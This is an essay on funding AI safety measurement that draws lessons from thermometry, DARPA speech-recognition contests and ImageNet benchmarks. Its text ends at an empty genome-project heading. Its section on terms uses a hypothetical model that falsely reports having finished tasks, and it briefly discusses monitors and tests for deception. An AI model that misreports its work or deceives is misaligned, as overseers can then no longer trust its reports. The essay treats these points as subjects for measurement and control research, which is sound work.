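# Building the Measuring Tools First: Lessons from Genomics, Climate Modelling and Computer Vision for Funding AI Safety

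## Measuring something before there is a theory of it

Researchers sometimes build instruments, collect reference data and agree on common tests before anyone has a working theory of what they want to measure. Craftsmen sold thermometers for well over a century before physicists defined temperature in a way that did not depend on a particular instrument. Some fields that worked in this order, including speech recognition and genomics, later advanced quickly. Their history is relevant to how to fund AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm.

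Foundations, governments and AI companies that fund AI safety research want to know, for example, whether a model would deceive its users. No accepted theory explains what inside a model produces deception, or what a correct measurement of it would look like. A funder can pay first for better measurement, for research into causes, or for safeguards that require neither. The choice depends partly on how well people can measure something without a theory of it. Philosophers have studied one such case, the thermometer, in detail.

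### Terms

Measurement infrastructure means the instruments, reference data, tests and common protocols that many research groups share and use to compare results. Inspectors, for example, check shop scales against standard weights so that a kilogram of flour is the same in every town. A testbed is a standard setting, dataset or model system on which people try rival methods, as tyre makers try different rubbers on one test track. A benchmark is a testbed with a fixed task and a score for ranking methods. The official fuel-economy test for cars is a benchmark because every car runs the same driving cycle and receives a score.

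In AI safety, science work is research meant to explain how models come to behave as they do and how to make them safe. Control work uses monitoring and restrictions to try to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not want. Suppose a model sometimes reports that it has finished a task when it has not. A set of test tasks that twenty laboratories use to count these false reports in the same way is infrastructure. An experiment that traces the false reports to a stage of training is science work, and a program that checks each report and halts the model when the check fails is control work. These categories are not sharply separated. For example, comparing the error rates of two checking programs requires a shared test, which is infrastructure.

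### Why build it early

The plainest reason to fund infrastructure early is that later work depends on it. In 1848, the British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a new temperature scale in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* and calculated it from steam measurements by the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault. Regnault had not yet published the density of saturated steam, so Thomson had to estimate it from approximate gas laws. He wrote that a fully satisfactory calculation would have to wait for the data.

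Another reason is that tables of the properties of steam help every engine builder equally, including those who contributed nothing, so each builder has a motive to let somebody else pay. Economists call such things public goods. The French government ordered Regnault's measurements to establish the physical data needed for a theory of the steam engine.

Thomson ranked a common scale, even an arbitrary one, next in importance to an absolute scale, because it let experimenters in different places compare their results exactly. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) finds that AI research lacks such a scale. If one group reports that its system is more robust than another's, using a metric it devised itself and never validated, nobody can compare that result with other studies.

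These are good reasons for wanting shared instruments, but they do not show that anyone can build sound ones early. Although shared instruments make results easier to compare, a flaw in the instrument can make wrong results agree, as it would if a hundred laboratories used the same faulty thermometer.

### Checking an instrument without a theory

An instrument is hard to check when there is no theory to determine the correct reading. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Cambridge, calls this the problem of nomic measurement (from the Greek for "law") and built *Inventing Temperature* (2004) around it. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, describe an experimenter who wants to know a quantity X, here temperature. The experimenter can't observe X directly, so has to infer it from something observable, Y, such as the height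 of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). Finding f by experiment requires matching values of X and Y, but the experimenter can't get values of X without already knowing f.

Measuring mass raises the same problem as measuring heat. Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that testing a theory of mass requires a reliable method of measuring mass, and showing that the method is reliable requires prior knowledge of how mass relates to force and motion.

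Some philosophers tried to remove the problem by definition. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a quantity is whatever a given operation measures. Mercury-temperature and alcohol-temperature would then be different quantities, and neither thermometer could be wrong. Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly with heat until people pick one as the standard. Tal objects to views like Mach's because experimenters chose their standard thermometer after long and detailed comparison of how well each type reproduced its own results, which is hard to describe as a mere convention.

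#### The fixed points

A thermometer's scale needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated his thermometers by his own standard. The NYU notes list fixed points that people proposed in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including a candle flame, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a motionless hand could bear. Freezing and boiling water became the standard, but boiling water also turned out to be a poor fixed point.

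Thermometers by the best makers gave boiling points for water that differed by two or three degrees Fahrenheit, according to the University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry*, an online supplement to Chang's work. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven to resolve the discrepancy. They found two causes. Boiling temperature varies with air pressure, so the committee set a standard pressure. The mercury in the stem could be cooler than in the bulb, so the committee had experimenters immerse the whole column. Trials on different days still gave different results, and the members admitted they did not know why.

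*The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) recounts how the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to drive out the dissolved air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled off explosively. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at exactly 100°C in a metal one. Chang repeated experiments of this sort and got differences of up to 3°C between vessels. He notes the irony that the thermometers used to find these differences had a scale that assumed water boils at 100°C. They could still detect the differences because a thermometer marked in one vessel only has to behave consistently to show that water in another vessel boils hotter.

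The committee's main recommendation was to hang the thermometer in the steam rather than the water. Henry Cavendish, who chaired the committee, had a theory of why steam should keep a constant temperature. De Luc found the theory unconvincing but accepted the recommendation because the readings did hold steady. According to the University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, better confirmation came 65 years later, in 1842, when François Marcet showed that even when water was above 105°C, its steam stood only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C. Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken found that steam can cool well below that point without condensing if the air contains no dust. The steam point had worked for a century partly because ordinary air is dusty, a condition nobody had known to specify.

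#### Between the fixed points

Thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings in the middle of the scale, even when 0 and 100 are marked at the same two fixed points and the space between is divided into equal parts. The NYU notes give the size of the gap for three liquids.

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
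| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find out which thermometer liquid was right. A mixture of a mass *m* of water at 0° and a mass *M* at 100° should be at 100 × *M*/(*m* + *M*), so equal parts should give 50°. On De Luc's 80-degree scale, when the calculated temperature was 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that nature had made mercury for thermometers.

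The formula holds only if each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and De Luc had no independent evidence for that. His test could therefore be no better than the theory of heat behind it. René-Just Haüy argued from one theory that the true temperatures of the mixtures must be lower than De Luc's figures, and in 1808 John Dalton argued from a rival theory that they must be higher.

In the 1840s, Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other when he varied their construction. Chang calls this property comparability. If thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same situation, at most one of those readings can be the temperature, and we don't need a theory of heat to see that.

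Mercury thermometers failed the test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C. Two air thermometers agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C, even though one held air at about three-quarters of the other's pressure. Not all other gases matched air, and a thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide differed from the air thermometer by almost three degrees near 320°C. Regnault chose the air thermometer for all temperatures above 100°C.

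Regnault's test assumes only that a real property has one value in a given situation, so it can't establish much. Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it was correct. If two types of thermometer had both passed the test but disagreed with each other, comparability would have given no reason to prefer either one.

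Agreement between instruments that work on different principles is stronger evidence, though it is not proof either. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks these had no better foundation than Wedgwood's. Their advantage was that they agreed with one another.

#### Thomson's absolute scale

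In 1848 Thomson wrote that the practical side of thermometry was as good as anyone could want, but that the theory lagged far behind. The scale in use depended on the behaviour of one substance, air. Thomson wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance, and he based it on a result from the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who had shown in 1824 that the work an ideal heat engine can extract from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. Thomson defined his degrees so that a unit of heat would yield the same amount of work in falling by one degree anywhere on the scale.

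A few years later the experiments of James Joule persuaded him that engines convert heat into work, which Carnot's theory did not allow, and in 1854 he revised the definition. In its new form, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfectly reversible engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

No such engine exists, so the definition alone cannot be used to measure temperature. According to the NYU notes, Thomson and Joule connected it to real instruments by comparing real gases with an ideal gas. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show absolute temperature exactly. An ideal gas would also keep its temperature when it flows through a narrow opening, while real gases generally cool a little. Joule and Thomson used the amount of cooling to calculate how far a real gas thermometer deviates from the absolute scale. For air, the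 error was about 0.04 degrees at 40°C and 0.4 degrees at 300°C. Regnault's choice had been a good one, and there was now evidence for this that did not depend on comparing thermometers with each other.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. People adopt a rough measure, use it to build knowledge they could not otherwise have had, and then use that knowledge to correct the measure. For temperature, the process began with touch. Early users trusted thermoscopes, devices that show warmer and colder without a numbered scale, because they mostly agreed with what the hand felt. Once people trusted thermoscopes, they could use them to correct the sense of touch. For example, a thermoscope shows that a bowl of lukewarm water has a single temperature, even though it feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold. In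 the NYU notes, Chang compares the process to using his scratched spectacles, through which he can see well enough to make out the scratches.

The last stage in thermometry has an explicit mathematical form. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier wrote the law for a real gas as

*pv* = (1 − φ)*RT*

where *p* is pressure, *v* volume, *T* absolute temperature, *R* a constant and φ a small correction for the gas's departure from the ideal. Estimating φ requires values of *T*, which nobody yet had. They put air-thermometer readings in place of *T*, estimated φ, recalibrated the thermometer with the result, and could then repeat the procedure with the better readings. This is circular, and it is legitimate if the corrections shrink with each round and if thermometers filled with different gases end up in the same place. Chang faults Joule and Thomson for stopping after a single correction,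 since one small correction does not show that the next will be smaller.

This process is not guaranteed to converge. The NYU notes compare it with Newton's method for solving equations, which starts from a guess and improves it by a fixed rule. The method may never reach the answer if the first guess is bad enough. Thermometry started close to the answer, and researchers had many independent ways to notice when it went wrong.

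Researchers disagree about whether other subjects have the same advantages. Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires can become reliable instruments the way thermometers did, partly because what counts as well-being is to some extent an ethical question. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* argues that a physicist can trace an unbroken chain of causes from the column of mercury back to the heat of the water, but that psychologists have great difficulty doing this for a mental trait. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, which concerns economists' experiments on how people divide money, takes a more hopeful view and treats early circularity as potentially productive. AI looks closer to psychology. Perrier observes that attributes such as robustness and alignment overlap and lack settled definitions, and that the systems themselves change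 with further training, whereas the water in De Luc's flask was at least the same kind of thing every time.

### How a shared measure can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can verify a trait such as personality directly; *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), evidence for construct validity includes tasks that cover all the important parts of the property, and scores that correlate with those of other tests for the same property but not with those of unrelated tests. Regnault's comparability is a weaker requirement, because a reasoning test could give each model the same score every time it was repeated and still measure how much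 of the test that model had memorised.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, but the same thing happens when a school drills pupils for one exam and their marks rise faster than their knowledge. The people who developed thermometers hardly faced this problem, because nobody gained from a higher reading, but AI developers have strong reasons to want high scores on the tests others use to judge them.

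Lock-in happens when people keep using a standard because switching is difficult or expensive, even though a better one exists. If a weather station switches to a new type of thermometer, its new readings can't be compared directly with its old ones, so the case for keeping the old type gets stronger as the records get longer. Comparability is one reason to build shared tools early, but it also discourages people from fixing them later.

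### What must come before what

In the history of the thermometer, measurement and theory developed partly in sequence and partly side by side. Nobody could have chosen fixed points without a rough sense of hotter and colder, Regnault could not have compared thermometers without fixed points to mark them by, and Thomson needed Regnault's steam data to calculate his scale. But Carnot, reasoning from general principles, published his theory of engines two decades before Regnault's results, and physicists argued for a hundred years about why water boils while using its steam to calibrate their instruments. Progress was also slow, with 161 years between Halley's complaint and Thomson's second definition.

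The question of whether measurement or theory comes first in a field has three parts: which results researchers could not have reached without a particular instrument, which they would have reached anyway, and how much they had to understand before they could build the instrument. In AI safety, this means asking whether researchers need better tests for bad behaviour before they can search for its causes, whether they need some knowledge of the causes before they can build better tests, and whether control work can go ahead while both remain unsettled.

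Control work can probably start without a theory. James Watt was improving steam engines in the 1760s, half a century before Carnot explained what limits their efficiency. But control work is likely to need measurement sooner than Watt did, because an engine that wastes coal raises the fuel bill, while a monitor that misses a harmful act may leave no sign of the miss.

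## Shared tests in speech recognition and computer vision

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into written words, and one of the main tasks in computer vision is naming the object in a picture. Researchers in both fields disagreed for decades about which approach was right, and neither field had a working theory of how people recognise words or objects. Progress sped up after each field adopted common data and a common score. Both fields had an advantage over the makers of early thermometers, who could not check their instruments against the true temperature. Anyone who speaks English can write down the words of a recorded English sentence, so a speech test can have an answer key without a theory of hearing.

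### How speech research lost its funding and got it back

In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academy of Sciences. Three years later Pierce published a much harsher letter about speech recognition. He argued that no machine could type out general speech unless it knew the language about as well as a native speaker does. He also complained that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment", and compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

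According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), Pierce's criticism largely ended American interest in funding this kind of research until 1986. The exception was a programme in the early 1970s funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Raj Reddy, in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, traces the thinking behind it to a study group that recommended in 1971 that speech systems combine six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay, a system in which separate modules, each specialising in one area, worked together on a sentence.

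DARPA returned to speech research in the mid-1980s and began running it as a competition. Koch and Peterson write that Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed in 1985 that laboratories compete for the highest accuracy on recordings new to them, and that Charles Wayne, who took over the work, organised the first contest in 1987. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Datasets*, credit the idea to Wayne. Wayne enlisted the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to prepare the data and the scoring. Every competitor had to share its methods afterwards.

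This became known as the common task method, in which all groups work on one published task and a neutral party scores them on data they have not seen. In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, Liberman (2016) lists its parts as a formal numerical measure, a body of shared training data and an open competition. The approach answered Pierce's complaint about method, because a funder no longer had to take a researcher's word that a system worked. Some researchers resented it, and one compared it to being back in first grade, but most of them took part because money was scarce.

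Other things changed besides the tests. Interactive AI Magazine's summary of a history that Wayne himself co-wrote also credits strong funding over many years, larger datasets and rapidly growing computer power.

### One round of tests, June 1988

David Pallett of the standards bureau wrote up the rules for the early rounds. His *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (1988) covers the June 1988 round, in which every system was tested on the same sentences.

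The recordings came from a collection called Resource Management, in which people read out sentences about managing naval resources, using a vocabulary of 991 entries. The designers set aside about half of the collection for testing, and the bureau held some of that half back for later years. For June it picked 300 unused sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers. Eight of the 12 also appeared in material that laboratories could have used for training. Training on those speakers would have made a system look better than it was, so researchers met in May and agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers.

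The bureau sent the recordings and a scoring program to the laboratories, which ran their own systems. Each laboratory had to do at least two runs, changing only the rules for which words could follow which. In one run any word could follow any other, and in the other the system used a fixed list of permitted word pairs, which reduced the effective choice at each point from about a thousand words to about 60. The output had to follow a standard spelling, because a scoring program would otherwise count some correct answers as errors. In 1987, for example, the company BBN had written San Diego as two words where the reference text had one, and Carnegie Mellon's system had marked a pronunciation of "citrus" with a number. The laboratories reported their errors for each speaker and gave the bureau their raw output for further analysis.

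The laboratories had the test recordings, so the bureau relied on them not to tune their systems to those sentences. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) bans such tuning but lets laboratories reuse the sentences to compare grammars, algorithms and system designs. Pallett recognised that this reuse amounted to training on the test and would limit the future use of the material. The remedy was to release new sentences for each round. Organisers of protein structure tests later went further and used structures that nobody had yet published.

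#### Word error rate

The scoring program lines up the system's output with the reference text and counts three kinds of error. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. With N words in the reference text, the word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "list the ships that reached the gulf today" and the system writes "list ships that reached a gulf port today". The system dropped the first "the", wrote "a" for the second and added "port". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5%, although the system got six of the eight words right. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

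The measure is crude because it counts a dropped "the" as heavily as a mistake in a ship's name. Pallett notes that dropped "the"s made up a large share of the errors of good systems, mostly without affecting the meaning. The measure was also inaccurate, because when two texts can be lined up in several ways, the program picks the one with the fewest penalties and so can match words by luck. It took a separate study to find this, in which Melvyn Hunt, a Canadian speech researcher, simulated sentences with known errors and compared those errors with the program's counts.

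| | True rate (%) | Program's estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good system: insertions | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| Good system: deletions | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Poor system: insertions | 100 | 73.2 |
| Poor system: deletions | 26.9 | 0.16 |
| Poor system: words correct | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The program missed nearly all the deletions for a poor system but was almost exactly right for a good one, so the measure became more trustworthy as the systems improved. Pallett could have removed the bias by having people mark where each word began and ended in every recording, but the bureau judged that this was not worth doing.

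### What happened to error rates, and to the losing methods

*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) reports that word error rates in the DARPA programme fell by a factor of five in five years. Laboratories took part in tests every six to nine months and quickly copied whatever had worked best for others. Between tests, each laboratory worked on its own with the same data and the same measure. Barocas and colleagues quote the speech researcher Kenneth Church as recalling that people who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour.

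Once a task became easy, the programme moved to a harder one, progressing from read sentences about ships to spoken airline enquiries, newspaper text and news broadcasts. Error rates from different tasks therefore do not form a single series. On news broadcasts, the best word error rate in a 1995 pilot was 27%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives 16.2% for 1997 and 13.5% for 1998.

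Methods that relied on rules written by language experts lost ground to the hidden Markov model, a statistical method from the late 1960s. It treats each speech sound as a short chain of states that a listener cannot observe directly. In the version Makhoul and Schwartz describe, a program analyses the recording every 10 milliseconds and matches each slice to the nearest of 256 standard sound patterns. Each state has a probability of producing each pattern and a probability of leading to the next state. Multiplying these probabilities along a chain gives the chance that a particular series of words produced the recording, and the program searches for the series with the highest chance. It learns the probabilities from recordings and their transcripts, without anyone having to mark where one sound ends and the next begins.

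Linguists had good theoretical reasons to reject modelling speech as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the present state. They knew that no human language follows such simple rules, and some dismissed the method as "dumb engineering". Reddy's answer, in hindsight, is that the model was an approximation rather than a claim about language, and that designers could improve it by putting more information into the states.

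Koch and Peterson describe the 1987 contest as the moment when a simple score settled a years-long argument. In their account, BBN's hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon, to everyone's surprise, and won decisively against a larger field the next year. Pallett's papers, however, show that the two systems were tested under different conditions in 1987. BBN's system had trained on the voices of the people it was tested on, and it ran on 100 sentences from four speakers. Carnegie Mellon's had not trained on its test speakers, and it ran on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. Each laboratory could use its own scoring software. Both systems also processed sentences that three visitors read aloud, but BBN first adapted its system to the visitors' voices. The narrow win is therefore weak evidence about which approach was better. By April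 1988, before the June round, Carnegie Mellon was reporting results from Sphinx, a new system that also used hidden Markov models.

It is also unclear how much of the fivefold improvement came from the tests. Makhoul and Schwartz estimate that modelling each sound separately for each set of neighbouring sounds cut errors by about half, as did adding information about how the sound was changing over time. They estimate that better handling of the joins between words and better estimates of the probabilities each cut errors by about 20%. If these gains multiplied, they would reduce errors to about 16% of their starting level, which is close to the improvement the programme saw. They cite papers for the two largest changes from 1986, the year before the first test, so the tests probably did more to spread good ideas and discredit bad ones than to produce new ones. That would still be a large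 effect in a field where, according to Pierce, nobody could tell whether a system had failed for an interesting reason.

Shared data can also spread the same bias to many laboratories. TIMIT, another speech collection from the DARPA programme, has ten sentences from each of 630 people, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Barocas and colleagues report that 70% of the speakers were men and 92% were white, and they link such choices to the racial and demographic biases of early speech systems. A laboratory that tested only on TIMIT would hardly have noticed these biases.

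### ImageNet

In 2007 most computer vision researchers worked with small sets of images. Fei-Fei Li, then a new professor at Princeton, had already made a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, which other groups had started using to compare their methods. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts how she decided to build a much larger set, and how a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". She had read an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and kept about 22,000 nouns for countable things.

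Li's team searched the web for pictures of each category and then needed people to check that each picture matched its category. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years to do this. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set. Barocas and colleagues put the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries. Koch and Peterson add that the platform allowed researchers to pay less than the minimum wage, which some have since said they regret.

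The set attracted little attention when Li's team published it in 2009, so she started an annual contest on a smaller version with 1,000 categories and 1.4 million images. Barocas and colleagues count 118 breeds of dog among the categories but only three kinds of person (a groom, a baseball player and a scuba diver). This odd mixture was not based on any theory of vision, although researchers at the time were interested in distinguishing similar-looking categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct category is not among a program's five best guesses.

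Eleven teams entered in 2010. The winner used a support vector machine, a well-understood statistical method that draws boundaries between categories, and did only slightly better than existing work. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and the winner, another support vector machine, barely improved on the 2010 result. Li began to wonder whether the project had failed.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. A neural network is a program made of many simple units whose connections change during training. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. The result surprised Fei-Fei Li, who had thought neural networks were outdated.

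#### Data, chips and an old method

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that detects the same small patterns in every part of an image. Yann LeCun had developed this type of network more than 20 years earlier, and banks used it in the 1990s to read cheques. The method for training it, backpropagation, had been popular since 1986. It works backwards from the network's errors to adjust each connection. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers in LeCun's 1998 network.

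A network a thousand times larger needed far more computation. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics chips made for video games, which did the work hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia had released software in 2006 that let programmers use such chips for other purposes, though investors disliked the expense. A network of that size also needs many labelled examples, because it can memorise a small set without learning anything that applies to new pictures. Before web search and Mechanical Turk, no university could have afforded to collect so many. Nobody designed the network, the chips and the labelled pictures to fit together. Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built ImageNet, which Nvidia did not have in mind when it developed its software.

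ImageNet supplied both the examples AlexNet learned from and a public score that sceptics could not easily dismiss. A better test without the training data would not have produced AlexNet. The score mattered mostly because it changed people's minds faster. Google bought the three researchers' company for $44 million within months, and publications on neural networks rose steeply from 2013. Neural networks would probably have prevailed without the contest, but later. Hinton's group had already had surprisingly good results in speech with the same kind of chip in 2009, and Koch and Peterson note similar trends on other image datasets and in language.

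### Whether the results held up on other data

Thousands of researchers tuned their methods on ImageNet for most of a decade. Statisticians warn against this, because people who keep choosing whatever scores best on one test will eventually pick methods that fit the quirks of that test. Several groups later checked how much of the progress was real.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. This suggests that researchers had not merely fitted their methods to the old test, since the most heavily tuned models should then have lost the most. The new images seem to have been slightly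 harder, because most of the drop disappeared when the team kept only pictures that a larger share of workers had matched to the category. Measured accuracy therefore depended on the level of agreement among workers, which nobody had known to hold constant.

Other groups checked the accuracy of ImageNet's labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag images whose labels looked wrong and then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's most widely used test set were wrong. By then the best programs made so few mistakes that label errors could account for much of the difference between them. Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the same images more carefully and found that the latest models had improved much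 less on the new labels than on the old. Developers had apparently begun to fit their models to the original labellers' habits.

ImageNot is the most demanding check. Its creators wanted a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, built from noisy web images. They trained each of the main network designs from the ImageNet years on it from scratch. This tests the designs and not just the finished models, which could have carried over something specific to ImageNet. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

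#### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who helped to create ImageNot, concludes that the ranking of models is the main thing that carries over from one dataset to another. Scores do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories that appears in more than 15,000 papers, also tended to do well on ImageNet.

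Mercury and alcohol thermometers likewise give different readings but rank baths of water in the same order from cool to hot. A ranking is enough for choosing between two network designs, but not for deciding whether a car can safely rely on a program to spot pedestrians. Many questions in AI safety also require more than a ranking. A developer can't decide whether a model is honest enough to release just by knowing that it is more honest than the last one.

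Hardt thinks this success was unplanned. Researchers put their test data on the internet, although according to statistical theory they should have kept it secret. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and says the field succeeded largely through luck. He expects less luck with language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can attempt almost any task in words.

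ImageNet models were all trained on the same pictures, but companies train language models on different and mostly undisclosed parts of the internet. A weaker language model can therefore rank above a stronger one because its training data included far more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task just before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

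Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, because adding weak models can change the order of the models already there. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the overall ranking adds up each model's places, with the lowest total in the lead. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads. Then two weak models join, which come last on the first two tasks but push A down to fourth place on the third by beating it. A now has 6 and B still has 5, so B leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt compares this to the paradoxes of voting systems. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes.

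People may also become unable to supply the right answers. When models are better than the people who grade them, researchers may use other models as graders, but these favour their own output. Statisticians can correct some of this bias with a small number of reliable human answers. But Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human answers would. Speech recognition and computer vision could do without a theory because people knew the right answers, and that is starting to change.

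### Whether benchmarks narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks rescued AI research from a stalemate and later left it with too few ideas. They base this on 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

From the 1950s to the 1980s, they write, AI was divided among rival schools. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic, Marvin Minsky wanted to build intelligence from many small interacting parts, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to imitate human problem-solving. These groups disagreed about what would count as success. They demonstrated their programs on toy problems such as stacking blocks, which rarely led to anything larger. DARPA gave leading researchers millions of dollars a year with few conditions, and its managers sometimes judged projects by how nervous the speakers looked. Benchmarks replaced all this with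 a single measure, a program's accuracy on a given task, which people could use without agreeing about the nature of intelligence.

The drawback, in Koch and Peterson's view, is that accuracy displaced other scientific values. Researchers in the 1990s often plotted how quickly a method learned from a small number of examples, and many cared whether a person could follow its reasoning. Tables of accuracy scores largely replaced those plots. If researchers need a record score to get published, their safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly. After 2012 the best method was always a neural network, and the most reliable way to improve it was to make it larger, which favoured companies with money and data. Publications on the other main approaches stayed level after 2013, while those on neural networks rose sharply. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after farms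 that grow a single crop.

Some of the people who built the system share the concern. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, worry that the literature is turning into a giant leaderboard with little place for insight or explanation. Church had helped to bring data-driven methods back into language research in the early 1990s. He and his colleagues wanted only "a seat at the table", but he later wrote that their success had left hardly any room for anything else.

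In 2017 two researchers compared neural network research to alchemy because nobody could explain why the methods worked. LeCun defended using them, replying that preferring weaker methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street lamp when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

The history in Koch and Peterson's own paper suggests a better reply. Benchmarks were in use for about 25 years before the monoculture appeared, and during that time support vector machines, decision trees, Bayesian methods and neural networks all had periods of success, partly because no single method was far ahead. Around 2012, one method became able to use much more data and computing power than its rivals, and large companies had both. Koch and Peterson accept that these material causes mattered. Benchmarks also helped two ideas that experts had written off, first hidden Markov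 models and then neural networks. In both cases, people who had not been persuaded by argument were persuaded by a public score. A field that relied on the judgement of senior researchers might have kept either one out for longer. And if one method is better, researchers ought to move to it. ImageNot suggests that the winning designs were better at more than the test they had won on.

This reply answers only part of the complaint. A contest helps an unpopular idea only when the idea is ready to win. Neural networks survived their losing years because Hinton and a few others kept working on them, and someone had to fund that work. The reply is weakest on qualities that the contests did not score. Koch and Peterson list the ability to explain a model's decisions among the things the field gave up for accuracy. Researchers now have to test language models for deception by their behaviour, partly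 because they cannot detect it by inspecting the models' internals. Shared tests sped up progress on what they measured, which is also why some people fear that safety tests will speed up capabilities. They did much less to help researchers understand the models, and the field later needed that understanding.

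## The human genome: maps and technology before sequence

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced shared reference data without a contest or a score. Its scientists worked out the order of most of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA and released the result for free. They had a better theory of what they were measuring than the early speech researchers did. Biologists had known the structure of DNA since 1953 and understood how cells use some stretches of it to make proteins. They did not know what most of the rest did, or which genetic differences between people lead to common diseases. So they could check whether a sequence was correct long before they could say what it did.

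### Maps and sequence

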